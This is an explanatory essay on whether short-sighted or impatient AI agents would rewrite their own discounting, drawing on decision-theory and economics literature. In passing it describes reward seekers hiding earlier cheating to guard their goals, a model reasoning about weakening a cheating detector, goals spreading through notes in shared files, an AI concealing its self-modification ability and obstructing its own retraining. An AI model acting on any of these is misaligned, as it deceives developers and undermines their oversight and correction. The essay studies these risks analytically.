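An agent might also make itself patient by mistake. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only agents that choose optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents that are slightly imperfect.

They consider agents with four kinds of flaw. An agent may choose options slightly worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future more steeply than it should. They call the last of these "impatient". For each flaw, they work out the most value the agent could lose.

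Only the agent that chooses slightly wrongly can get worse over time. Suppose its choice at the start falls short of the best one by at most ε, measured in discounted value, and it can earn at most 1 unit per step. Then the expected value it loses from step t onwards, compared with keeping its original rule, is at most

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent's error at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent can lose. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this bound, so the bound can't be tightened much.

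Steeper discounting makes the deterioration faster, because the future sooner matters so little to the agent that a disastrous change falls within its margin of error. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss reaches its maximum of 10 units at step 67, whereas with γ = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 2 units at step 9.

Tětek and colleagues find that impatience alone doesn't make an agent corrupt itself. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.5 when the correct one is 0.9. It can take 1 unit now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 unit at every later step. It values both options at 1, so it might take the unit now. By the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 9, so taking the unit now loses 8 units. This loss is large, but its upper limit stays the same over time and doesn't depend on whether the agent can modify itself. The agent chooses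 perfectly by its own discount factor, so it doesn't adopt a rule that looks worse by that standard.

The stamp collector could make the kind of mistake that grows. If it is careless about differences of less than half a stamp, it might make itself patient at any time after 11:42 p.m., because by then the change would lose it less than half a stamp. Knowing that it is careless might not help, because in this model any reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

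Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. The theorem also doesn't predict which way an agent will drift. It might become patient or acquire some other decision rule that is poor by its original preferences. The paper leaves agents with a fixed end date and no discounting to future work, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the midnight cut-off.

### Drift after training

An AI's goals can also shift while people are using it. One online analysis from 2026 covers this for AIs that want reward. An on-episode reward seeker wants reward only in its current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker also wants reward in other episodes, such as reward for every copy of the same model.

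An on-episode reward seeker may not resist drifting towards wanting reward in other episodes too. Both motivations are for reward, so very little has to change. It might be enough for the AI to start thinking of itself as the whole model instead of one running copy. A slight shift towards caring about other episodes also barely affects what the AI does in this one, so it doesn't reduce the reward the AI currently wants.

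A short-horizon AI does resist a sudden shift toward patience if the shift would change its behaviour before the horizon. The stamp collector, for example, refuses to start weighting both days equally because it would lose 40 stamps today.

But the size of each step matters. Suppose the collector has already drifted to giving tomorrow's stamps a weight of 0.0039, just below the 0.004 at which it would build the press, and the next step would take it to 0.0041. By its preferences at that point, ordinary collecting scores 100 and the press scores 60 + 39 = 99, so this step has a gain of −1 instead of −40. With smaller steps, the loss at the crossing is smaller still, and every other step has a gain of zero. A collector that foresaw the whole sequence in the morning would count the full loss of 40 stamps and refuse the first step. It wouldn't refuse if the later steps came after midnight, because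 it doesn't count losses after midnight.

An AI that leaves notes for its later copies could drift in this way. According to the analysis, the notes might turn on-episode reward seekers into beyond-episode ones after developers have finished most of their testing. But if developers keep training the AI while people use it, and episodes affect one another, the training might restore the narrower goal.

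Short-sightedness can also weaken an AI's resistance to training that narrows what it cares about. A beyond-episode reward seeker may care about other copies of itself, but only for a short period of calendar time. For example, a stamp-collecting AI might want stamps for every copy of itself running today and not care about tomorrow. The copies would help one another until midnight, but they wouldn't goal-guard (behave well in training to avoid having their goals changed), because the change would come too late to matter to them. The analysis gives this as one reason to expect that training will often turn beyond-episode reward seekers into on-episode ones.

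Training exerts this pressure when episodes interact. Suppose developers reward an AI in one episode for honestly describing how it behaved in an earlier one. An AI that wants reward across episodes might hide its earlier cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, and it would then score badly on the description. Similarly, an AI that neglects its own part of a shared coding project to help other copies may get less reward for that part. According to the analysis, current training mostly lacks such interactions but will probably have more of them, and an AI might respond by guarding its wider goal instead of losing it.

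The wider goal might also come first, because the text AIs learn from usually refers to all copies of a model by one name, as if they were one thing, and developers often train a consistent character across copies. The analysis cites one piece of evidence, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. When they asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector, although nobody would use the detector on it in that episode. The analysis considers this weak evidence because of how the researchers made the model.

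Among near-future AIs that seek reward in one of these ways, the main author tentatively puts 55% on on-episode reward seekers, 25% on beyond-episode reward seekers that guard their goals, and 20% on beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. The author doubts that near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, and thinks their sense of self is easy to change. These figures are one person's reasoned judgement about which kind of AI developers are likely to end up with, not measurements. The analysis also warns against assuming that an AI that starts out on-episode will stay that way.

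Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, considers what might happen when some copies of an AI have short-term goals and others have long-term ones. A copy might acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it realized that nobody was giving out reward any more and started reflecting on what it wants. It could then spread the goal to other copies through memory files, chat channels or shared code. Redwood Research thinks long-term goals are somewhat likely to prevail, because nearly all of them give an AI a reason to recruit others, while a goal such as maximizing the current reward gives it little reason to protect its influence.

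The stamp collector shows why this contest could be so uneven. Suppose yesterday's copy somehow became patient and argued for the printing press in a note it left in a shared file. Today's copy reads the note and ignores it, since the press would lose it 40 stamps. It doesn't delete the note either, because that would take a minute, lose it 0.07 stamps, and benefit only later copies. The note can stay there for months until some copy finds it convincing. If one copy in a million did, a model with several million conversations a day would produce a few patient copies daily.

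Redwood Research describes the whole piece as speculation. Its closest real example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". Redwood Research thinks this trait was accidental and spread from one output to another. The example suggests that traits can spread between copies, but it isn't evidence that long-term goals displace short-term ones.

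The available experiments are only indirectly relevant. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI working on long tasks has to learn to step back and reconsider its plans, and that this habit might eventually lead it to reconsider its basic goals. In its preliminary tests on models including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, more capable models stepped back more often and had less stable preferences. Those models are now old, and the tests didn't examine time horizons.

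### Giving the agent a reason to resist

Developers could try to solve the problem by giving the agent a preference against becoming patient. If the stamp collector counts becoming patient as a loss of 5 stamps, a change that takes effect after midnight is worth −5 stamps to it instead of 0. It would then refuse the change if offered one stamp, but still accept it if offered six. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent has no such preferences. Tětek and colleagues do too, but they list them as a subject for further research.

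It is hard to decide what the penalty should cover. If it covers only the collector's own decision to rewrite itself, the collector can still build a patient successor, or do nothing while a note in a shared file changes its later copies. A similar problem came up in an online discussion about agents designed to be indifferent to certain events. One participant proposed assigning zero utility to any outcome in which the agent shuts itself down, so that it couldn't gain by leaving a successor. Another replied that this might help but wouldn't make the design reflectively stable, since the agent could still build such successors without shutting itself down. Lucassen and colleagues note that early research also failed to find a reflectively stable utility function that makes an agent indifferent to being shut down while still having it pursue some other goal.

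Redwood Research recommends the broader approach of giving an AI a stable character with several layers of principle against developing a desire for power. It also recommends limiting how copies of the AI communicate and checking the AI regularly while it is in use, neither of which requires the AI to resist anything. To test these measures, it proposes that researchers control a small fraction of an AI's actions with the worst possible intent and see whether that intent can spread to the rest.

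A penalty that covered every way of becoming patient would close the loopholes, but the collector would then care about something other than the stamps it has by midnight. Suppose its developers plan to retrain it at one in the morning, and the retraining will make it patient. Without the penalty, the collector has no reason to interfere, but with it, the collector would give up as many as 5 stamps today to stop them, for example by hiding whatever had made them want to retrain it.

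## When the agent's horizon moves forward with time

So far, the stamp collector's horizon has been fixed at midnight tonight. But a short-sighted agent might care about whatever is near, so its horizon would move forward as time passes. For example, an agent that always cares only about today and the next two days ignores Thursday when it chooses on Monday but counts it when it chooses on Tuesday.

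Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates the difference with champagne on 26 September. A person might look forward to it because that date is their birthday or because it is soon. The first reason is as strong in June as in September, but the second gets stronger as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's preferences time-consistent if its best plan, including its response to each possible observation, remains its best plan as time passes. A cut-off on a fixed date meets this condition, but one that always lies the same distance ahead doesn't. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a fixed lifetime for this reason.

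A moving horizon breaks one step of the proof that a short-horizon agent gains nothing by becoming patient. The proof assumes that an unmodified agent will carry out the best plan by its present preferences. If its later versions have different preferences, they may abandon that plan. V(stay) is then the value of what those later versions will actually do, and a self-modification that keeps them to the plan can have a positive in-horizon gain. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) says that such an agent has to treat its future selves as, in some sense, other agents.

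### Constant discounting leaves nothing to correct

A moving horizon causes no such trouble if the collector multiplies the value of stamps by a constant factor γ for each day of delay. On Monday it gives Tuesday's stamps a weight of γ and Wednesday's a weight of γ². On Tuesday the weights are 1 and γ. Both weights have grown, but Wednesday's stamps are still worth γ times as much as Tuesday's.

If the collector can have X stamps on Tuesday or Y on Wednesday, on Monday it prefers the X stamps when γX > γ²Y, and on Tuesday when X > γY, which is the same condition. With γ = 0.1, for example, 10 stamps on Tuesday beat 50 on Wednesday by 1 to 0.5 on Monday and by 10 to 5 on Tuesday. The collector is extremely impatient, but on Monday it already agrees with the choice it will make on Tuesday, so it gains nothing by changing how it will choose.

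A person who discounts at a constant rate and decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957. Strotz calls this the "harmony case". He showed that if the weights on future spending depend only on delay, discounting at a constant rate is the only kind with this property.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose way of discounting changes as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent only if the weights it later gives to the dates still ahead are a constant multiple of the weights it gave them earlier. If Monday's collector gives the next three days weights of 4, 2 and 1, Tuesday's can give those same days 8, 4 and 2, but not 4, 3 and 1. Weights attached to calendar dates always pass this test, however irregular they are, so a collector that always counts stamps from the last Friday of the month double is time-consistent.

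Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AI's preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But we can't work out how likely training is to produce each discount curve by counting the possible curves. The argument also seems to leave out weights attached to dates.

### A horizon that is always three days long

Now suppose the collector gives equal weight to today and the next two days, and no weight to anything later. It normally collects 100 stamps a day. On Tuesday it will be able to build a printing press, which would reduce Tuesday's total to 60, leave Wednesday's at 100 and produce 10,000 stamps on Thursday.

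Tuesday's collector counts Thursday, so it scores the press at 60 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,160 and ordinary collecting at 300. It will build the press. Monday's collector doesn't count Thursday. By its preferences,

V(stay) = 100 + 60 + 100 = 260

V(change) = 100 + 100 + 100 = 300

where the change is to make Tuesday's collector ignore Thursday. G = 40, so Monday's collector would give up nearly 40 stamps to prevent an investment that would bring in 10,000. Its self-modification would make it less far-sighted.

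The two versions of the collector disagree only about whether stamps made on Thursday count. If the press produced its 10,000 stamps on Wednesday instead, Monday's collector would want it built.

After the change, the collector cares about the next two days when it is Tuesday and only one day when it is Wednesday, so its horizon has become a fixed date. Monday's collector doesn't mind what it will care about from Thursday onwards, as long as that doesn't affect anything earlier. It might then care about nothing, or go back to looking three days ahead.

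A moving cut-off can also make an agent put something off forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent cares only about the present step and the next one, and can take a reward once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Similarly, a dealer might offer the collector 50 stamps on Monday, 67 on Tuesday, 75 on Wednesday and 80 on Thursday, with the offers continuing to rise in the same way. On Monday the collector prefers 67 tomorrow to 50 today, so it waits. On Tuesday it prefers 75 tomorrow to 67 today, so it waits again. It never accepts and ends up with nothing. A collector with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would plan on Monday to accept on Wednesday, and would follow that plan.

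If Monday's collector foresees the endless delay, it can take the 50 stamps itself, so making Tuesday's version accept would gain it 67 − 50 = 17 stamps. But it may not need to change Tuesday's version. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that knows how its preferences will shift and treats its later selves as opponents in a game. Suppose Wednesday's collector will refuse. Tuesday's collector then accepts, because it would get nothing on Wednesday and doesn't care about Thursday. Monday's collector can therefore wait for its 67 stamps, and changing Tuesday's version would gain it nothing.

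In a second, equally stable pattern, the Monday, Wednesday and Friday versions would accept and those in between would refuse. Monday's collector then takes only 50. Lattimore and Hutter say that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how an agent would settle on one pattern, and see this as another reason to use time-consistent preferences.

### Present bias

Present bias, a special preference for the present over all later times, is the clearest case in which an agent wants its later versions to be more patient. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is an extra factor below 1 that applies to everything after the present. A 2018 lecture by Laibson simplifies this to β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so today has a weight of 1 and every later day 0.5.

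Suppose a collector with these weights can do a task on Tuesday that costs it 6 stamps that day and returns 8 on Wednesday. The value of the task depends on when the collector considers it:

On Monday: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = +1

On Tuesday: 1 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = −2

Monday's collector wants the task done, but Tuesday's collector will refuse to do it. So V(stay) = 0, V(change) = 1 and G = 1. Monday's collector would give up as much as 1 stamp today, or as many as 2 of Tuesday's stamps, to make Tuesday's collector patient.

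Raising the weight that Tuesday's collector gives Wednesday from 0.5 to just over 0.75 would be enough for this task. But Monday's collector weighs the two days equally, so it would rather make Tuesday's collector do the same. With a weight of 0.8, Tuesday's collector would still refuse a task that loses 6 on Tuesday and gains 7 on Wednesday, even though Monday's collector wants that task done too.

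Monday's collector doesn't want to become patient on Monday, though. Suppose it could also do the same kind of task today, giving up 6 stamps now to get 8 tomorrow. It values this task at −2. If it became patient immediately, it would do both tasks, for a total of −2 + 1 = −1. If it became patient at midnight, it would do only Tuesday's, for a total of +1. Strotz noticed the same pattern in people who say "I resolve, starting next . . .", and in the United States Army's practice of offering volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. The furlough attracted people who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start right away.

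The same present bias can lead the agent to put off changing itself. Suppose making the change costs 5 stamps, and there will be a 6-and-8 task on each of the next ten days. If Monday's collector makes the change today, all ten tasks get done, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. If it waits until tomorrow, it loses the first task, but the cost of the change counts only half as much, for a total of 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, so it waits. Tuesday's collector faces much the same choice and waits too. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who keeps meaning to clean their room tomorrow for the same reason. If the agent foresaw that its later versions would also keep waiting, it would compare 5 with 0 and make the change today, so the problem arises from its mistaken belief that a later version will do it.

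The motive to change also gets weaker as the agent becomes more short-sighted. If the weight on later days is β, Monday's collector values the 6-and-8 task at 2β, and Tuesday's collector refuses it whenever β is below 0.75. The gain from the change is 1 stamp when β = 0.5, 0.02 stamps when β = 0.01, and zero when β = 0, so an agent that doesn't care about the future at all won't give up anything to make its later versions care more.

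In these examples the later version either does the whole task or none of it. Laibson's lecture has a case where effort can vary continuously. An effort of e lowers utility by ½e² now and raises it by e later. The agent plans in advance to make an effort of 1, but when the time comes it makes an effort of only β. With β = 0.5, the agent's valuation in advance is 0.25 for the planned effort and about 0.19 for the effort it will actually make. Making the later version follow the plan would therefore gain only about 0.06, because that version already does part of what the earlier one wanted.

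### Hyperbolic discounting

Present bias simplifies hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Psychologists have found discount curves of roughly this shape in people and animals. In the simplest form, a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the weights from today onward are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that will choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it takes the 16. For Monday's agent, V(stay) = 8 and V(change) = 10, so it would give up as much as 2 to bind Tuesday's agent to the later reward.

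The change they describe freezes the agent's present weights. The new weight is 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the modification. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent gives that day a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, just as it did on Monday. It again scores the options at 8 and 10, so this time it waits.

Freezing has a large effect over time. On the day of the change, the agent gives up a stamp only if it gets at least 2 the next day. The unmodified agent would demand the same on every later day, but the frozen agent demands only 1.5 after one day, about 1.09 after ten days and less than 1.003 after a year. So an agent that is very impatient today could deliberately build a successor that will be very patient in a year.

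The table compares the weights that different agents give to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

| Agent | Monday's weights | Tuesday's weights if it stays as it is | What Monday's agent wants Tuesday's to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor of 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Stay as it is |
| Always cares about three days | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Ignore Thursday |
| Present bias of 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Weigh all three days equally |
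| Hyperbolic | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Use the ratio 6:4:3 instead of 6:3:2 |
| Always cares about one day | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No preference |

Freezing the weights lets whichever version of the agent acts first impose its preferences on the rest. If Tuesday's hyperbolic agent made the change just before its choice, it would freeze the weights at 1 for Tuesday and 1/2 for Wednesday, and take the 16. Once any version has frozen the weights, all later versions agree with it, so they have no reason of this kind to change themselves again.

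### Confusing the two curves

In informal discussions, people often confuse exponential discounting, which multiplies value by a constant factor for each step of delay, with hyperbolic discounting. In the 2019 discussion about making AI systems safer by giving them short half-lives, a participant correctly said that an AI won't alter its discounting if the relative value of results 10 and 20 seconds away stays the same when both are delayed by another 10 minutes. The participant first thought that a hyperbolic curve had this property, but worked through the algebra and found that the exponential curve does.

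With a half-life of 10 seconds, the earlier result is worth twice as much as the later one in both pairs. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is in seconds, it is worth about 1.9 times as much in the first pair but 1.02 times in the second. So the worry that a capable AI would rewrite its own discounting is justified for a hyperbolic curve but not for the half-lives in the proposal.

The hyperbolic AI would keep the weights it has on the day of the change, which still favour that day over the next. It wouldn't stop discounting or switch to an exponential curve.

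The shape of a discount curve is separate from its steepness, although people also use "hyperbolic" to mean very impatient. Looks points out in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) that an exponential discounter may prefer a smaller reward that comes sooner, but won't reverse that preference as the rewards get closer. The collector with a discount factor of 0.1 demands 10 stamps tomorrow for one today, while the hyperbolic collector demands only two. Yet only the hyperbolic collector has a reason to change itself.

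Looks calls hyperbolic discounting irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy disagree, at least by the economists' definition of rationality, which requires only that an agent have complete and consistent preferences at the time of choice and act on them. Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent can both be rational and want different things, just as two people can. Monday's agent loses something by its own standards whether or not the discounting is called irrational, so the case for expecting an AI to change itself doesn't depend on who is right.

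Another common claim is that all non-exponential discounting is inconsistent. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* makes this point with the example of a person who expects a large bonus in 2010. In 2008 they plan to spread the money over 2010 and 2011, but when 2010 arrives they want to spend it all at once. The claim is true if the weights depend only on delay. An online comment, *Any temporal discounting other than temporal is provably inconsistent*, points out that the proof applies only to agents that keep re-indexing their weights to the present, and asks what would follow if an agent could change itself to use a fixed schedule. The frozen hyperbolic agent does this, and it is consistent from then on even though its weights never follow an exponential curve.

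A reversal in behaviour also doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe several other explanations, including temptation that a person feels only when choosing for the present and doubt about whether someone will deliver a promised reward. So if an AI takes the sooner reward after planning to wait, we can't tell from that alone whether it would want to change itself.

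### How strong the motive is

How much an agent gains from changing itself depends on how well it can do without the change. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a safe reward now that it values at 8, or go on to a second step. The second step offers rewards it values at 9, but its later self would choose rewards that it now values at only 5. The agent foresees this and takes the 8. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one's later selves will follow. Changing the later self would then gain the agent only 9 − 8 = 1, whereas an agent that failed to foresee the problem would get 5 instead of 9, a loss of 4.

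Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent loses little if its weights shift only slightly over time. Measured by its first-step weights, the loss from its later changes of mind is at most about the sum of the shifts from one step to the next. Little harm therefore comes from rounding errors in a constant discount factor, or from cutting off a consistent set of weights at a distant enough step. But they construct a case in which the loss comes close to this limit, so small shifts can add up over a long period. They think serious problems are rare in game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like the dealer's growing offers.

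An agent may have other ways to control its later versions. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI might reduce its future self's intelligence or resources, or restrict its information, so that the future self finds it safer to follow the earlier plan than to trust its own judgement. They also list reasons why an AI might leave its preferences alone:

- Its developers may have blocked such changes.
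- It may dislike changing its preferences, or not want to give up one goal for another.
- It may want to hide its ability to change itself until humans no longer control it.
- The change may take time that it could spend on something more urgent.
- It may expect to travel near the speed of light or close to a black hole, where clocks run at different rates, so that it can't rely on elapsed time to set its weights.

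The evidence from people is mixed. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. According to Laibson, more than two-thirds of the domestic assets that American households held in 1994 were hard to sell quickly, which helps protect savings from impulsive spending. But people have other reasons to own houses and pensions. Ericson and Laibson report that people are usually willing to pay little for a commitment whose only purpose is to restrict their own later choices, even in experiments designed to measure the demand for it. They treat the reason as an open question. Strotz's explanation was that people also value keeping their options open, because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have.

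Some pigeons in experiments learned to commit themselves in advance to a larger, later reward, according to Picoeconomics, the website of psychiatrist George Ainslie's research programme. But neither pigeons nor people can simply rewrite their preferences, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that can. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier work that modelled agents with this ability.

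### Dates that have no weight

The stamp collector that cares only about its own day has a moving horizon too, since on Tuesday it will care about Tuesday's stamps. By Lattimore and Hutter's definition it is time-inconsistent, because Monday's collector is content with plans for Tuesday that Tuesday's collector will reject. But Monday's collector loses nothing when that happens. It values the 6-and-8 task at 0 × (−6) + 0 × 8 = 0 and wouldn't give up anything to get it done.

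Freezing the weights an agent gives to future dates settles disagreements about dates it already cares about, but any date with zero weight stays at zero. The hyperbolic collector can end up very patient only because it gave some weight to the distant future from the start. On the first day, it values a stamp a year away at 1/366 of a stamp today. With a constant discount factor of 0.5 per day, it would value the same stamp at 1 divided by a 110-digit number.

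An agent with both present bias and a moving cut-off would want its later versions to be more patient about some dates and less patient about others. Suppose the collector gives today a weight of 1, each of the next two days a weight of 0.5, and everything later a weight of 0. Monday's collector will still pay up to 1 stamp to have Tuesday's version do the task that costs 6 stamps on Tuesday and returns 8 on Wednesday, because Wednesday is within its horizon. Now suppose the task returns 20 stamps on Thursday instead. Tuesday's collector values it at −6 + 10 = +4 and will do it. Monday's collector gives Thursday no weight, so it values the task at −3 and would pay up to 3 stamps to prevent it, however large the return.

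## Rewards for patience that arrive before the horizon

The stamp collector again cares only about stamps it gets before midnight tonight. The proof that it gains nothing by becoming patient also relied on the assumptions that patience affects today's stamps only by diverting effort, and that nobody rewards the collector for being patient. But a more far-sighted collector might make better plans for this afternoon, or someone might give it stamps today because of what it will do next week. Becoming patient would then get it more stamps before midnight, so it would make the change. In most of these cases, though, a narrower change would bring in the same stamps while sacrificing less.

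### Computing further ahead on the same day

Suppose the collector cares about stamps until midnight but computes consequences only one hour ahead. At noon it could spend an hour registering for an evening auction, losing 4 stamps now but winning 20 at eight o'clock. Its calculation stops at one o'clock, so it doesn't register, and it collects 50 stamps between noon and midnight. With a planner that computes twelve hours ahead, it would register and collect 66. If installing that planner loses it 2 stamps, V(change) = 64, V(stay) = 50 and G = 14.

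But the collector has to work out G with the planner it already has. In a calculation that stops at one o'clock, the new planner loses 2 stamps and brings in nothing, so G appears to be −2. The collector can approve of a planner that looks further ahead only if it has an estimate of what happens after its calculation stops. Chess programs make such an estimate when they score the position at the end of their search. The collector might base its estimate on records of earlier days when it planned further ahead and ended up with more stamps.

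The collector's horizon is still midnight, so it has no use for a planner that looks further ahead than that. At eleven in the evening, it only needs to look one hour ahead.

There is an exception if the collector can't get the better planner separately, perhaps because the only way to get it is to copy a patient AI's code, including its preferences. The collector would still gain 14 stamps from the planning, so it would accept the new preferences too if they diverted fewer than 14 stamps' worth of effort before midnight. It would then be patient in the full sense, as a side effect of getting the planner.

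### Thirty stamps today for fifty tomorrow

A trader offers the collector 30 stamps today in return for 50 tomorrow. The collector normally has 100 stamps by midnight, so the deal would bring it to 130, and it would like to accept because it gives no weight to the 50 it would owe. But tomorrow's collector would not hand over the 50, either because it wants tomorrow's stamps for itself or because it still cares only about the midnight that has passed and has no reason to bother. A trader who can read the collector's code foresees the default and refuses, so V(stay) = 100.

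Now suppose the collector first instructs itself to hand over 50 stamps at nine tomorrow morning, whatever else it wants by then. The trader reads the instruction and completes its side of the trade. V(change) = 130 and G = 30, minus the fraction of a stamp that the collector loses while writing the instruction. *Non-myopia stories* describes a similar trade, in which the collector ensures that money will appear in the other party's account the next day. The post presents this as a way for an AI with strictly short-term goals to act as if it had long-term ones.

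The trade depends on the trader being more far-sighted than the collector. If the trader weights both days equally, giving up 30 stamps today for 50 tomorrow is worth it as long as the chance of payment is above 60%. A trader who gives tomorrow's stamps half weight values those 50 at only 25, even if payment is certain, and won't make the offer.

The trader must also be able to tell whether a collector has the instruction. A trader who believes every collector will pay the unchanged one as well, so V(stay) rises to 130 and G falls to zero. A trader who distrusts every collector will pay neither. Everitt and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of trade.

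The instruction also has to last. Today's collector has no motive to delete it once the 30 stamps arrive, because deleting it takes time and brings in no more stamps before midnight. But tomorrow's collector, if it wants tomorrow's stamps, can gain 50 by deleting it just before nine. So today's collector has to protect the instruction from a collector with the same skills as its own.

This commitment is stranger than that of the agent with present bias, which binds its later self to a plan whose results it cares about. The collector cares only that the trader expects to get the 50 stamps, not whether the trader gets them, so a convincing fake lock would serve it just as well. The collector will build the fake if that takes less time, so the trade leads to a real commitment only if the trader inspects the lock well enough to make faking it harder than building a real one.

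The collector is also a bad negotiator. Because it gives tomorrow no weight, it would promise to hand over 50,000 stamps tomorrow as readily as 50, and it would agree to become patient in exchange for a single stamp today. This may be more dangerous for its owner than for the trader. Redwood Research warns that adversaries might manipulate fitness-seekers, AIs that want something like reward, into helping to disempower their developers, because many such AIs need so little to be satisfied.

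### When a promise is enough

Patience would not replace the instruction in this trade. A collector that weighted both days equally would value the deal at 30 − 50 = −20 and turn it down. If it had already taken the 30 stamps, it would keep the 50 it owed unless defaulting would lose it more than that later. The trader does best with a collector that is short-sighted when it agrees to the deal but still reliably pays when the stamps are due.

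Patience is more useful when both sides gain from continuing to deal with each other. *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990) uses a model of trust as part of how an economist might explain corporate culture. The payoffs used here come from *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a set of study notes on the chapter, but are multiplied by ten and put in terms of stamps. Each morning, a dealer decides whether to entrust the collector with an album to sell. If the collector is honest, each gains 10 stamps. If it cheats, it gains 20 and the dealer loses 10. If the dealer doesn't trust it, neither gains anything. Once the collector has cheated a dealer, that dealer never trusts it again.

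Honesty brings the collector 10 stamps a day for as long as the arrangement lasts, which is worth 10/(1 − β) in total at a daily discount factor of β. Cheating brings 20 stamps once, so honesty is worth at least as much if β is at least 0.5. The dealer knows that the collector with a midnight cut-off would cheat, so he keeps the album and the collector gets nothing. If the collector can raise its β to 0.5 in a way the dealer can check, the dealer hands over the album, the collector sells it honestly, and G = 10.

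This is an exception to the argument that a short-horizon agent gains nothing by becoming patient, because the collector makes itself care about tomorrow for a benefit it gets today.

This exception easily fails. A collector that gives tomorrow's stamps a weight of 0.5 will also build the printing press if it gets the chance. That would lose it 40 stamps today, so G would be 10 − 40 = −30. An instruction never to cheat this dealer would earn the same 10 stamps without leading the collector to build the press. The collector has a reason to prefer patience only if the dealer can check its patience but not the instruction, or if no instruction can cover what the dealer wants.

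The second case may be fairly common. In *A Retrospective*, Itoh (2016) explains that Kreps was thinking about long-term employment, where it is too costly or even impossible to write down in advance what each side should do in every situation. An instruction can cover a promise to sell an album by Friday, but not a promise to look after someone's collection for five years, because too much could happen that neither side has foreseen. The owner might pay only for an AI that cares what happens to the collection. Even then, the owner would be paying for concern about one collection over five years, which is much narrower than wanting as many stamps as possible over all time.

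### Selling a good name before midnight

Kreps also showed how people who will soon be gone can have a reason to protect a reputation that outlasts them. In the model, a seller active for only one period buys a trading name with a clean record, uses it and then resells it, but cheating would make the name worthless.

If the price of the name is p stamps, an honest seller gains −p + 10 + p = 10 over the day, and a cheat gains 20 − p. Honesty is better if p is above 10. At a price of 15, for example, the cheat gains only 5.

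A collector that can sell its name at eleven in the evening will therefore deal honestly all day, even though it doesn't care about tomorrow. The 10 stamps are already part of V(stay), so patience can't add them. A buyer could also get the collector to build the press. If someone would pay more than 40 stamps for the finished press before midnight, building it gives the collector more than 100 stamps today, and a buyer who cares about tomorrow's 10,000 stamps could easily afford that. When buyers look further ahead than a short-sighted agent does, the agent has a reason to do much of what a patient one would do, so it gains less by becoming patient.

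Tomorrow's buyer pays 15 stamps for the name only because they expect to sell it again the day after. If everyone expects the name to be worthless, nobody buys it, and today's owner may as well cheat. *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) calls it a shortcoming that the model allows both outcomes, and the study notes call the trusting outcome the most fragile one. A known final date would destroy it. The last owner would have nobody to sell to and would cheat, so nobody would buy the name from the previous owner, who would then cheat too, and so on back to the first day.

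Economists disagree about whether a firm's reputation can still be sold when customers notice the sale. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2002) finds that owners about to retire have as much incentive to work hard as young ones if they can sell the firm's reputation, but that the market can collapse if customers see the firm change hands. Hakenes and Peitz model doctors' practices in Germany, where every patient notices a new doctor, and find that reputations still sell. A good doctor will bid more for a practice because he keeps the most profitable patients, while a bad one soon loses them. Patients are therefore right to expect a good successor. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) finds that owners who can sell their trademarks get the full value of their reputation at the sale but earn smaller premiums while they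 are active. For the collector, that would put much of the reward into a single late payment, which is worth nothing to it if it arrives after midnight.

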